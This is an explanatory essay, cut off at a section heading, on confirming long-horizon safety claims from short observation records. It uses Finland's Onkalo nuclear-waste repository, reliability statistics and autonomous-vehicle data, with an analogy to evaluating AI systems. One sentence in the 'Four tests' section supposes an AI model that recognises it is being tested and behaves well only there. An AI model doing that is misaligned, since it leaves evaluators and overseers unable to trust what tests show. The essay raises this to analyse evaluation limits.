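# Confirming long-horizon safety claims from short monitoring windows

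## The long claim and the short record

Geological disposal means burying the most hazardous radioactive waste several hundred metres down in stable rock and then permanently sealing the tunnels. The main concern is spent fuel from nuclear reactors, which must stay isolated from people for hundreds of thousands of years. In October 2026 Finland became the first country to license a spent fuel repository to operate. Sweden, France, the United Kingdom and the United States are also pursuing geological disposal.

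Anyone who approves a repository accepts a long-horizon claim, which is a claim of safety over a period, or in conditions, far beyond the monitoring window. The monitoring window is the period in which people can observe a system before they make the decision that depends on those observations or lose access to the system. For a repository, the window is some decades, perhaps a century, while the claim can cover a million years. Whether such a short record can support such a long claim depends on how the repository could fail, which in turn depends on how it is built.

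### Canister, clay and rock

Finland and Sweden use the same basic design, KBS-3, which grew out of work that the Swedish waste company SKB began at the end of the 1970s. *The barriers in the KBS-3 repository in Forsmark* (Birgersson, 2016) describes the design for the site SKB has chosen, about 120 kilometres north of Stockholm.

The fuel goes into a canister 4.8 metres long and just over a metre across. A cast-iron insert carries the mechanical load, and a copper shell five centimetres thick protects the iron from corrosion. A full canister weighs about 25 tons, according to SKB's *Our methodology*. It stands in its own hole in the floor of a tunnel, surrounded by a buffer of compacted bentonite clay.

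Bentonite swells as it takes up groundwater, so it closes any gaps left by installation and presses against both the copper and the rock. SKB requires the wet clay to have a hydraulic conductivity of at most 10⁻¹² metres per second. At that limit, if the water pressure fell by one metre of head across each metre of clay, a layer of water about three centimetres deep would pass through in a thousand years. Substances that attack copper, mainly sulphide, therefore have to diffuse through the clay rather than being carried in by flowing water.

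The rock keeps the waste away from people. It also keeps the copper and clay in conditions they can survive, with little flowing water, no oxygen and enough dissolved salt, since very dilute groundwater can break up the clay and carry it off. Each canister contains its waste completely unless it fails, in which case the clay and rock are meant to delay and disperse the release.

A failure mode is one specific way in which the system could become unsafe, with its own cause and timing. SKB's assessment for Forsmark dismissed several, such as freezing of the clay, but could not rule out erosion or earthquakes, which are mainly risks for the period after this century. Dilute water might arrive during an ice age, or after a very long temperate period, and strip the clay from about one percent of the holes over tens to hundreds of thousands of years. Sulphide could then reach the copper faster,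 and Birgersson reports that the loss of one of the most exposed canisters within a million years "cannot be excluded". Earthquakes are most likely when a retreating ice sheet takes its weight off the bedrock, and a slip of more than five centimetres along a fracture that crosses a hole might break the canister in it. SKB judged it unlikely that earthquakes would damage any of the 6,000 canisters within a million years.

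### What the regulator judges

A safety case is the structured argument and evidence with which a developer tries to show that a system is safe enough. *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013), a reference document from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), explains what a safety case for a repository contains. The developer presents models of how the site and the barriers will change, data for those models, and other lines of evidence that can make up for the weakness of any single argument. The developer must also list unresolved questions and state how confident it is, and readers decide whether to share that confidence.

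The case comes in successive versions. An early version may rest on fairly generic assumptions about the rock, while the version that supports a construction permit needs much more factual detail about the site. Each version is used to decide whether to take the next step. If it isn't convincing, the NEA document allows for further study, a different design, a different site, or even retrieval of waste already underground, provided the repository is still open.

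Regulators may also set a numerical risk limit for the safety case to meet. In Sweden, the annual risk of harm to a representative person in the most exposed group must not exceed one in a million, and the developer must evaluate safety over a million years. Monitoring cannot measure such a risk directly, so the developer calculates it. Observations can only inform or test the calculation's inputs and assumptions.

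### Onkalo in figures

Onkalo, Finland's repository for used nuclear fuel, lies in 1.9-billion-year-old bedrock at Olkiluoto on the west coast. Posiva, a waste company owned by two nuclear utilities, applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021. The Finnish regulator, STUK, began reviewing the application in May 2022 and gave a favourable opinion in August 2026. STUK assessed long-term safety over at least 100,000 years and up to a million, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*. The government granted the licence on 22 October, according to Posiva's announcement, *Historiallinen päätös* (2026).

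*Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Posiva may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, which will fill about 3,300 canisters. The company plans to place at most 60 canisters a year. Disposal should continue until the 2120s, after which Posiva will backfill and close the tunnels and the state will take over responsibility for the fuel. Posiva must give the regulator, STUK, an updated justification of long-term safety within ten years. The licence runs only to the end of 2070, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026), so roughly the second half of the planned disposal period falls after it expires.

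That gives several candidates for the monitoring window, depending on which decision the observations are supposed to inform.

| Window | Length | Share of 100,000 years | Share of 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to updated justification | up to 10 years | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Licence to its expiry | about 44 years | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Licence to closure | about 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

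If the million years were a single calendar year, a century of operation would take up its first 53 minutes.

Even these ratios overstate the record. When the government made its decision, Onkalo had never held any fuel. Posiva had drilled the first hole meant for a real canister only that August, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026), and it is not allowed to start operating until STUK has done a further inspection. At 60 canisters a year, no more than 600 can be in place when the updated justification falls due, which is less than a fifth of the total. Because the canisters go in over about a century, the average one will have been underground for only about half that time when the repository closes, and the last for almost none.

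A second reason not to rely on the ratio is that it treats the first century as a small random sample of the whole period, when conditions in that century are unusual. The fuel is at its hottest, the clay is still taking up water, air has recently been in the tunnels, and there is no ice sheet. A hundred good years would therefore sample only the opening phase. Even if every year were the same, the arithmetic of failure-free years would be discouraging.

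The licence can still be reasonable, because STUK based its judgement of Onkalo on a safety case, not on an operating record. That case rests on four decades of preparation, including studies of the materials and the site.

### Why nobody expects to see a release

Repository designers aim for passive safety, which means that the barriers keep working without maintenance, power or monitoring. One reason is ethical. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Monitoring of geological repositories for high level radioactive waste* (2001) starts from the principle that the generations who benefited from nuclear power should not leave the burden of its waste to others. Another reason is practical. Future societies may lose interest in monitoring or the ability to do it, so, according to the NEA document, a safety case must not depend on it.

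According to the foreword of the IAEA report, designers intend a repository to isolate waste for many thousands of years, so measurements in the surrounding environment should not show any increase in radioactivity from it. Monitoring has purposes other than detecting such an increase.

A sound repository would produce this result, but so would many unsound ones. SKB worked through a hypothetical case for Forsmark in which each of the 6,000 canisters has a millimetre-wide hole from the start, with the clay in place and working. By the standards of the design this is a catastrophe, since the canister's main function is to stay sealed. Yet in the calculation, which Birgersson summarises, no radioactive material leaves a canister for about 1,000 years. The holes widen over a further 10,000 years, and the doses then peak at about 30 times the level that corresponds to the Swedish risk limit,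 though still below natural background radiation.

The time between the start of observation and the first moment at which a failure mode produces anything measurable is its latency. In this case the latency is ten times as long as the whole operating life of Onkalo. The effect on the evidence can be put as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the system is sound than if it is not:

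likelihood ratio = P(no release seen in 100 years | sound) ÷ P(no release seen in 100 years | every canister pierced)

The probability of a century without a release is very nearly 1 whether or not the canisters are sound, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also very nearly 1. Someone who started with odds of nine to one that the canisters were sound should still put them at about nine to one after a century without a release.

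The absence of a release is very weak evidence of safety, but it is not worthless. SKB also calculated a case in which every canister has a large hole and the clay does not work at all, and the dose rises to about three times natural background within some hundreds of years. Long monitoring might detect a failure that large. The calculations also come from the applicant's own models, and are for Forsmark rather than Olkiluoto. A critic who thinks the models overstate the delay should give a clean record somewhat more weight than SKB would, because if the critic is right, a bad repository might leak early enough for someone to notice. A reading that showed fuel leaking from a canister would count heavily against the safety case, whoever was right about the delay.

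### What monitoring is for

If monitoring will probably never show a release, it needs some other justification. The IAEA report lists five purposes: to inform management decisions during construction and operation, to improve understanding and test models, to give society confidence, to build an environmental database for later generations, and to guard against the theft of fissile material. A coarser division is more useful for judging what a short record can confirm. Monitoring can detect a failure, test the assumptions behind the safety case, and reassure the public.

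Detection is the hardest of these, and not only because of latency. The clay buffer blocks access to the canister almost as soon as the canister is in place, and a monitoring cable or borehole through the clay could itself become a path for a leak. Wireless sensors avoid this problem, but they may not last long and are hard to check once they are out of reach. Groundwater flow also complicates detection. While the tunnels are open and drained, water flows towards them, so an early leak would be more likely to show up in the drainage water than in a well outside. Water starts to flow from the repository back into the surrounding rock only after the tunnels have been sealed and have filled with water, and by then the monitoring staff have left.

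Testing assumptions is more promising, because it does not require anything to go wrong. The safety case implies predictions about the near future as well as the distant one, including how groundwater pressure responds to excavation, how heat spreads from the fuel, and how fast the clay takes up water. Operators can compare some of these predictions with measurements within decades. To avoid disturbing the real barriers, the IAEA report suggests a heavily instrumented pilot section, in the repository or in similar rock nearby. It also calls for operators to state at the start what range they expect for each measurement and what they would do about a reading outside it. This is sensible, because a prediction adjusted after seeing the data tests very little. According to the report, some aspects of the system are likely to behave differently from the forecast. The operator would then have to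 show that the difference does not affect long-term safety, and if that proved impossible, a different disposal solution might be necessary. How much a successful forecast tells us about a failure 50,000 years away depends on whether the processes people can observe early are the ones that matter later.

The measurements that most reassure the public can have the least bearing on the long-horizon claim. A century of clean well water may greatly increase public confidence, and the people who live near Olkiluoto have every reason to want it, but the water would be just as clean in the pierced-canister case. A report that the clay is wetting more slowly than predicted might alarm people, even though it would give engineers information they need.

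### The same step with AI systems

Developers of AI systems also draw conclusions that go beyond what they have observed. Before release, a developer and sometimes an outside evaluator test a model on fixed sets of questions and tasks, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and check whether it can do certain dangerous things, such as break into a computer network. During early use after release, the developer can watch usage logs, automated alarms and complaints, often while limiting who may use the model or what it may do. But people usually want a conclusion about a later situation, with far more users, longer tasks under less supervision, many copies working together, or a more capable successor. The conclusion is therefore meant to hold in a capability regime, which is a range of AI ability and deployment conditions, where developers have not yet observed behaviour.

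Both inferences extrapolate from observations in one range to a claim about another. At Onkalo the ranges differ in time, and the claim is about the same canisters in the same rock thousands of years later. With AI very little time may pass, but the number and kind of situations change, or the model itself does. Both inferences therefore depend on a premise about what stays the same between the two ranges, and observations from the first range can't establish that premise alone. For the repository, one such premise is that the clay will keep shielding the copper when the groundwater changes. For an AI system, it might be that a model which refuses a harmful request in a test will also refuse it in the middle of a week-long task, or that its successor will.

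## What a record without failures proves

Suppose Onkalo operates for a century with a perfect leak detector on every canister, and no detector ever goes off. No real repository will have such a good record, so this hypothetical one shows the most anyone could learn by counting failure-free years.

### The 3/n bound

The hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of time for a system that has not yet failed. Assume for now that it has a constant value h. Let n be the number of unit-years observed, so that ten canisters watched for one year count the same as one canister watched for ten. The chance of seeing no failure is then

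P(no failure) = exp(−hn)

A high hazard rate makes a clean record unlikely. To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set the probability of such a record to 5%. That gives hn = ln 20, or about 3, so h is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, at least one failure would have occurred more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound, and it also applies when n counts miles driven or AI outputs sampled.

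If Posiva places its 3,300 canisters evenly over 100 years, they will average 50 years underground by closure, for a total of 165,000 canister-years. The upper bound on the hazard rate is then 1.8 in 100,000 per year. At that rate, a canister's chance of failing within 100,000 years is 1 − exp(−1.8), or about 84%. A century without failures would therefore be compatible with nearly 2,800 canisters eventually failing.

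This is the worst rate that fits the data. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but no one could show that from the operating record alone. To bring the bound down to 1% of canisters failing within 100,000 years, Posiva would have to watch all 3,300 for about 9,000 years.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Even the 84% depends on the generous assumptions that people would notice every failure, that canisters fail independently, and that the hazard rate never changes.

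Real canisters have no leak detectors, so a failure becomes visible only after some latency. The most recent years of each canister's record therefore provide no evidence, because a failure in those years would not have shown up yet. With a latency of 50 years, the 165,000 canister-years shrink to about 41,000, and the bound on the hazard rate rises fourfold. With a latency of 100 years or more, no canister-years remain and there is no bound. SKB's pierced-canister case has a latency of about 1,000 years, so n is zero however many canisters are in the ground.

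The canisters probably would not fail independently, because they share a design, a manufacturing process and a body of rock. A bad weld may affect only one of them, but groundwater with more sulphide than expected could affect thousands. In the extreme case, either all the canisters fail together or none do. A century without failures then counts as a single 100-year trial, and the upper bound on the hazard rate is 3 in 100 per year, which is far too high to support a safety claim about 100,000 years.

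Software engineers have tried to make failures independent by having separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reviewed the experiments and found that reliability improved much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. There is even less reason to assume that canisters built to a single design fail independently.

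The assumption of a constant hazard rate may do the most damage. Engineers often describe ageing with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to age t is

P(survive to t) = exp(−(t/η)ᵏ)

Here η sets the timescale and k sets how the hazard rate changes with age. The rate is constant if k = 1, rises in proportion to age if k = 2, and rises with the square of age if k = 3. If k is below 1, the rate falls with age, as it does when the main danger is a manufacturing defect that causes early failures. The table gives the largest share of canisters that could still fail by each age, using the same 95% test and the same century without failures at Onkalo.

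| k | Hazard rate | Failed by 1,000 years | Failed by 10,000 years | Failed by 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls with age | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4% |
| 1 | constant | 1.8% | 17% | 84% |
| 2 | rises with age | 24% | almost all | almost all |
| 3 | rises with the square of age | 97% | almost all | almost all |

If bad welds were the only danger, as in the first row, and people could detect them, a century without failures would be good evidence of safety. But the copper keeps everything out until corrosion penetrates it somewhere, so the hazard rate from corrosion can stay near zero for a very long time and then climb steeply. Dilute water and earthquakes would also raise the rate later on.

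A century with zero failures is compatible with every row, so the record doesn't show which row to use. Choosing k requires knowing how canisters fail.

### Even odds for as long again

The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This is less strict than it looks, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that rate would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini, who studied computers on which lives depend, asked whether anyone could confirm that a system met this requirement.

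They treated the unknown failure rate λ in a Bayesian way, which means giving it a probability distribution and revising that distribution as evidence comes in. To represent an observer with almost no prior knowledge, they began with every value of λ equally plausible. After a time T without failure, high values have become implausible, and the distribution is T·exp(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t over this distribution gives

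P(no failure for a further t) = ∫ exp(−λt) · T·exp(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t)

If t equals T, a system that has run without failure for a given time has a 50% chance of running for as long again without failure.

For a repository with 100 years of clean operation, the formula gives a 100/100,100, or 0.1%, chance of lasting another 100,000 years. Reaching even odds would take 100,000 years of observation, and reaching 95% would take 1.9 million. These figures treat the repository as one unit whose canisters all survive or fail together. If the canisters were fully independent, T would be 165,000 canister-years, and each canister would have a 62% chance of lasting 100,000 years. The estimate for each canister therefore depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the record.

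Nobody is as ignorant as the starting distribution assumes. It treats a failure rate between one and two a year as just as plausible as a rate between zero and one, which is absurd for a copper canister. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, and therefore works out what an observer would have to believe beforehand to reach the desired conclusion. In its example, engineers test a system for 1,000 hours and want even odds that it will last a million, the same ratio as a century to 100,000 years. Two observers who reach 50% after the test had nearly all of that confidence before it began, one starting at 46% and the other at 49.9%.

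In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini kept their basic message but changed some of the details. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the number of test hours was less often the limiting factor. Doubts about the test itself mattered more, including whether it would detect a failure if one happened (the leak-detector problem again). Requirements had also become stricter. The proposed protection system for a new British reactor type had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier.

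The authors also rejected a common reading of their paper, that software can never be shown to fail less often than some fixed figure, such as once in 10,000 demands. They had proposed no such figure because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They said that if they were rewriting the paper, they would put more weight on how confident people can be in a claim. They also saw advantages in estimating the probability that a system has no dangerous faults.

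### Starting from a strong prior

Because STUK had a safety case to judge, it had a strong Bayesian prior, meaning high confidence before any operation. A prior like that changes the answer a great deal, though a clean record may add little to it.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Few experts could justify one. Any smooth curve they pick will include assumptions that nobody has argued for, and when there are no failures, those assumptions can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only one or two statements that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this system has no dangerous faults." It then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those statements leads to the worst conclusion.

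A claim that a system has no faults is especially useful for supporting claims about long periods of operation. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) calls a system perfect if it will not fail however long it operates. Its example is a safety system that must respond correctly to every demand in its lifetime. For 99% confidence that the system will survive 100 demands, its probability of failure on each one must be about 1 in 10,000, and for 10,000 demands it must be about 1 in a million. But someone who is 99% confident that the system is perfect can be at least 99% confident that it will survive any number of demands.

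Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out what failure-free operation adds to such a belief. The assessor supplies a probability P that the system is perfect and says nothing about how bad it would be otherwise. The authors proved that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate. They did this for systems that respond to separate demands. In continuous time, the chance of surviving a further t after a clean period T becomes

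[P + (1 − P)·exp(−λ(T + t))] ÷ [P + (1 − P)·exp(−λT)]

We now find the λ that makes this as small as possible. A very high λ lowers it little because the system would almost certainly have failed already, and so does a very low λ because the system will probably survive the further period too. The worst value lies in between, where a flawed system could plausibly survive the observation period and then fail.

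| Starting point | Next 100 years, after 100 clean years | Next 100,000 years, after 100 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no prior knowledge, T/(T + t) | 50% | 0.1% |
| 50% probability of perfection | at least 83% | at least 50.2% |
| 90% probability of perfection | at least 97% | at least 90.07% |

Together, the prior and the failure-free record give a strong guarantee for the coming century. Over 100,000 years, almost all of the guaranteed confidence comes from the prior, and a hundred years without failure raises it only from 90% to 90.07%. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that the guarantee falls back towards P as the horizon lengthens.

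This may be too pessimistic, since a flawed system need not have exactly the most inconvenient failure rate, and the paper says that anyone with strong reasons for a particular prior should use it. But it also shows how a prior that seems cautious can mislead. An assessor might assume that every probability of failure per demand from 0 to 1 is equally likely for a faulty system. Such a system would fail half the time on average, so a short run of successes would seem to show that the system is not faulty. The equivalent for a repository would be to assume that bad canisters leak quickly, which SKB's calculation of the pierced canisters contradicts.

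Perfection also means something weaker for copper than for software, because copper can corrode after it is made, whereas a correct program stays correct. SKB does not claim that its canisters at Forsmark are perfect. The nearest equivalent is a claim that no process in the rock there can breach a canister within a stated period.

### When a longer record lowers confidence

The conservative calculation still assumes that test results are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who doubts this assumption. The assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. As successful tests accumulate, worst-case confidence in the 1-in-10,000 claim first rises and then falls.

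A long enough run without failures starts to look too good. A system that only just met the stricter target would fail about once in 100,000 demands, so after millions of successes it becomes more plausible that the tests were all easy or that failures went unnoticed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found the same pattern for software that decides when a vehicle should intervene. In their worst cases, any doubt about independence eventually drives confidence towards zero.

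A system that might be perfect escapes the fall, because perfection also explains an endless run of successes. But Salako and Zhao show that confidence then reaches a ceiling of

θ ÷ [θ + (1 − b)φ]

where θ is the prior probability of perfection, φ is the prior probability that outcomes tend to repeat themselves, and b is the failure probability that the assessor wants to rule out. Their example of a nuclear protection system has θ = 0.7. If φ were 0.1 and b were tiny, the ceiling would be 87.5%, and no further testing of the same kind could raise it. Applied to a repository, this means that a century of silence from sensors deep underground should prompt someone to ask whether the sensors still work.

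### What millions of miles have shown

These methods are much more likely to work for autonomous vehicles than for repositories, because a company can run many cars at once and see crashes immediately. In 2013, human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the 3/n rule, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A widely cited study by the research institute RAND reached the same number.

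*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to recalculate how many failure-free miles are needed for 95% confidence. If assessors are 90% confident beforehand that the vehicles are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million. 95% confidence means odds of nineteen to one. Assessors who start at 90% already have odds of nine to one, so the driving only needs to roughly double them, while those who start at 10% have odds of one to nine and need them multiplied by 171. With either prior, no amount of clean driving supports a claim that the vehicles are more than 100 times safer, because the assessors gave no reason to believe that beforehand.

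Waymo, a robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. It estimates that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But at the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles of driving would lead to only about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that the cars have a lower death rate.

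Researchers got answers much sooner for more common events. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, Kusano and colleagues had found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million Waymo miles. After 56.7 million, they could compare eleven types of crash. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in these places is strong, and it comes mostly from observed crashes, which let researchers estimate a rate directly. A repository has no such minor failures to count.

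The vehicle record covers only the conditions in which the vehicles drove. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. Zhao and Salako's group calculated how much more testing a fleet needs when it moves to a new city after 69 million clean miles in the old one. If the assessors are certain that the new city is no more dangerous, they need no further testing. If they are 99% sure, they need another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, another 170 million. The 170 million miles exceed what the old city required because the assessors' strong prior was about the old city.

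More evidence from old conditions cannot make up for doubt about new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a vehicle has completed 200 driving scenarios in new conditions without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off, so a longer record from the old conditions would barely help. The assessor's prior beliefs help set that limit. A repository will also face new conditions when an ice sheet arrives, and nobody will be able to run extra tests in those conditions.

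### Where the prior must come from

The record of similar systems is one possible source of evidence. *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) considers three hypothetical earlier products from the same family, each with ten million demands and no failures. For most of the priors tried, a new product had only about a 75% chance of getting through ten million demands without failing. However long each product ran, three products give little evidence about how much one product differs from the next. Spent fuel repositories don't have even three completed records, and later repositories will be able to copy Onkalo's methods long before anyone knows whether it lasted.

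Expert judgement is another possible source, but Strigini and Povyakalo warn that people are usually good at judging probabilities only where they get regular feedback. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but no expert has been able to check a forecast about a canister 50,000 years from now. A repository expert's claim to be 90% confident therefore deserves little weight without the reasons behind it.

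Prior confidence in a system's safety has to come from how the system works. For vehicles, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests a safety subsystem that is separate from the machine-learning software and simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Confidence in that subsystem could then provide part of the prior that road testing cannot.

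A strong prior is easier to justify for a repository than for complex software. Littlewood and Strigini observe that engineers can design a physical structure to withstand more stress than it will meet, if they know which stresses matter and the structure responds to them smoothly. Software usually fails both conditions, since an ordinary combination of inputs can make it fail. Copper in a known chemical environment is more likely to meet them. The prior for a repository therefore has to come from evidence about the processes that could breach a canister: how fast they run, what would speed them up, and how much margin the design leaves. Researchers can collect much of that evidence within decades, in laboratories and in the rock, without waiting for a canister to fail.

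## Which early indicators are diagnostic

In a repository's first decades, the fuel heats the clay, groundwater soaks into it, the clay swells against the copper canisters, and the rock settles around the new tunnels. Engineers can measure much of this, but the measurements help predict the state of a canister in 50,000 years only to the extent that they would have been different if the canister were going to fail.

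### What perfect monitoring leaves behind

The likelihood ratio (LR) of a reading, P(reading | sound) ÷ P(reading | unsound), converts an observer's earlier odds into the odds they should hold afterwards:

odds of soundness after the reading = odds before × LR

An early indicator is diagnostic of a later failure mode if its likelihood ratio for that failure mode is far from 1. "Unsound" covers many failure modes, and an indicator that is informative about one can be worthless for another.

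Suppose an assessor gives a repository a 90% chance of being sound, a 5% chance of being unsound in a way that would show within the monitoring window, and a 5% chance of being unsound in a way that would not. The monitoring is perfect, and it finds nothing.

| State of the repository | Before | Chance of finding nothing | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Unsound, would show in the window | 5% | 0% | 0% |
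| Unsound, would not show | 5% | 100% | 5.3% |

A sound repository always gives a clean result, and an unsound one does so half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, so a clean result raises the odds that the repository is sound from 9:1 to 18:1, a probability of 94.7%. The latent share has grown slightly, and another century of perfect monitoring would not change any of these numbers.

Confidence after a clean result depends more on how the assessor divided the initial 10% of doubt between visible and latent faults than on how good the sensors are. If the doubt was split evenly, a clean result raises confidence in the system's safety to 93.8% when the sensors catch 80% of the faults that show in the window, and to 94.7% when they catch all of them. Perfecting the sensors therefore adds about one percentage point. With perfect sensors, confidence rises to 98.9% if the assessor put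 9% on visible faults and 1% on latent ones, but only to 90.9% if those shares are reversed.

Nobody can measure that division, and two competent experts could disagree widely about it. But the latent share can shrink in only two ways. Evidence from outside the monitoring can show that a failure mode is impossible or very unlikely, or someone can find an indicator that reveals it early.

### Four tests

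An indicator does this if a repository that will fail in a particular way already gives different readings from one that will not. That requires four things:

1. The quantity lies on the causal path to the failure. Subsidence of the ground above the tunnels is easy to measure, but it has little to do with whether copper corrodes.
2. The process is active within the monitoring window.
3. The signal is large enough to measure above the noise. Noise includes instrument error, and also any harmless process that leaves a similar trace.
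4. The rival hypotheses predict different values.

An indicator helps to choose between hypotheses only if they predict different readings. This is easy to overlook when a quantity changes dramatically and can be measured closely. For example, the surface of a canister warms to just under 100 °C and then cools for centuries. A thermometer could track this to a fraction of a degree, but canisters with good and bad welds cool in the same way, so the likelihood ratio for a bad weld would still be 1. Testing an AI model poses the same problem if the model recognises the test and would behave well in it regardless of what it does later.

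A simple formula combines the size of the signal with the difference between the predictions. Let a sound repository predict the value a and an unsound one the value b, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the instrument reads exactly a, then

LR = exp[(a − b)² ÷ 2σ²]

An indicator's diagnostic value depends on how far apart the two predictions are, not on how much the reading has changed since last year. When the predictions are three standard deviations apart, the likelihood ratio is 90, which would take an assessor from even odds to about 99%. The ratio falls to 7.4 at two standard deviations, 1.6 at one, and 1.005 at a tenth of one.

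The error σ also has to include uncertainty in the predictions. If experts think the clay around a canister could take anywhere from thirty to three thousand years to become wet, almost any moisture reading will fit their prediction, so a match is weak evidence that they understand the clay.

### The copper canister

The canister suits these tests because critics have proposed several ways it might fail early. During the Swedish licence review, some of those consulted and two of the regulator's own outside experts argued that canisters could fail much sooner than SKB had calculated, perhaps within 1,000 years. *Exploratory what-if analysis of some debated canister failure modes* (Strömberg, Sonnerfelt and Öberg, 2019) describes how the regulator's reviewers provisionally assumed that each proposal was true, without judging its merits, and estimated how many canisters would fail and when.

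The timings in the table below come from their analysis, and the answers in the last two columns follow from how each process works.

| Process | On the path to failure? | Active in the first decades? | Measurable? | Different reading if the canister will fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay taking up water | Yes, it loads the copper and shuts out gas | In wet holes; dry ones may take several thousand years | Yes | Yes for bad clay, hardly for bad copper |
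| Temperature | Indirectly | Yes | Easily | Only if the heat damages the clay |
| Sulphide supply | Yes | Yes | In groundwater; with difficulty at the canister | Yes |
| Pitting | Yes | Yes, if it happens at all | Only on copper that someone digs up | Yes |
| Cracking under slow load (creep) | Yes | Hardly, in the dry holes where critics expect it | Strain, on an instrumented dummy | Not before a crack starts |
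| Clay erosion by meltwater | Yes | No | Nothing to measure yet | No |
| Earthquake shear | Yes | Very unlikely | Yes | No |

Sulphide supply is the most diagnostic early measurement, and the corrosion rates show why it is a better indicator than the corrosion it causes. When the clay around the canister is wet and intact, sulphide can reach the copper only by slow diffusion through water, and it removes at most a few nanometres of copper a year. While the clay is still dry, hydrogen sulphide gas from microbes in the tunnel backfill can reach the copper much faster. Corrosion can also concentrate in small pits. The pitting factor, the deepest pit's depth divided by the average corrosion depth, ranges from 5 to 25 in published measurements.

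| Conditions | Rate, nm per year | Depth after 20 years | Time to penetrate 50 mm at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, intact clay | about 5 | 0.1 micrometre | 10 million years |
| Corrosion by oxygen-free water, as some critics propose | up to 100 | 2 micrometres | 500,000 years |
| Sulphide gas through dry clay | up to 400 | 8 micrometres | 125,000 years |
| Sulphide gas, with a pitting factor of 25 | up to 10,000 | 0.2 millimetres | 5,000 years |
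| Clay eroded away | up to about 700 | not yet started | 71,000 years |

Sulphide in wet clay is expected to corrode the copper to a depth of only a tenth of a micrometre, about a thousandth of the thickness of a sheet of paper, and the canister is out of reach behind the clay. Even when researchers dig up test packages and examine the copper in a laboratory, this corrosion would be hard to measure separately because air trapped at the start also corrodes the copper. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that this early corrosion is no more than a millimetre deep, but that limit is five times the depth of the worst pit after 20 years and 10,000 times the depth expected from sulphide. Depth alone could therefore mislead. The corrosion products would be more informative, since oxygen leaves copper oxide and sulphide leaves copper sulphide.

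The fast rates also depend on a supply of sulphide and organic matter that may run out. SKB estimates that dry clay and backfill contain enough for a few millimetres of general corrosion in the most exposed holes. That is too little to cause failure by uniform thinning, but two millimetres concentrated by a factor of 25 would be just enough to pierce the shell, after 5,000 years at the maximum rate. The reviewers thought this improbable because even partial wetting of the clay cuts the supply and pitting factors seem to fall with time. In their calculation, only a few canisters failed this way, over a long period.

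Twenty years of corrosion may be too slight to detect, so it makes sense to measure its causes instead. The amounts of sulphide in the groundwater, organic matter in the backfill and gas in the clay are measurable now. Someone who expects rapid pitting and someone who expects almost no corrosion should predict different values for at least some of them. A low supply of sulphide would count against every hypothesis in which sulphide corrodes through the canister, but would have no bearing on those in which the copper cracks for mechanical reasons.

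### The wet holes go first

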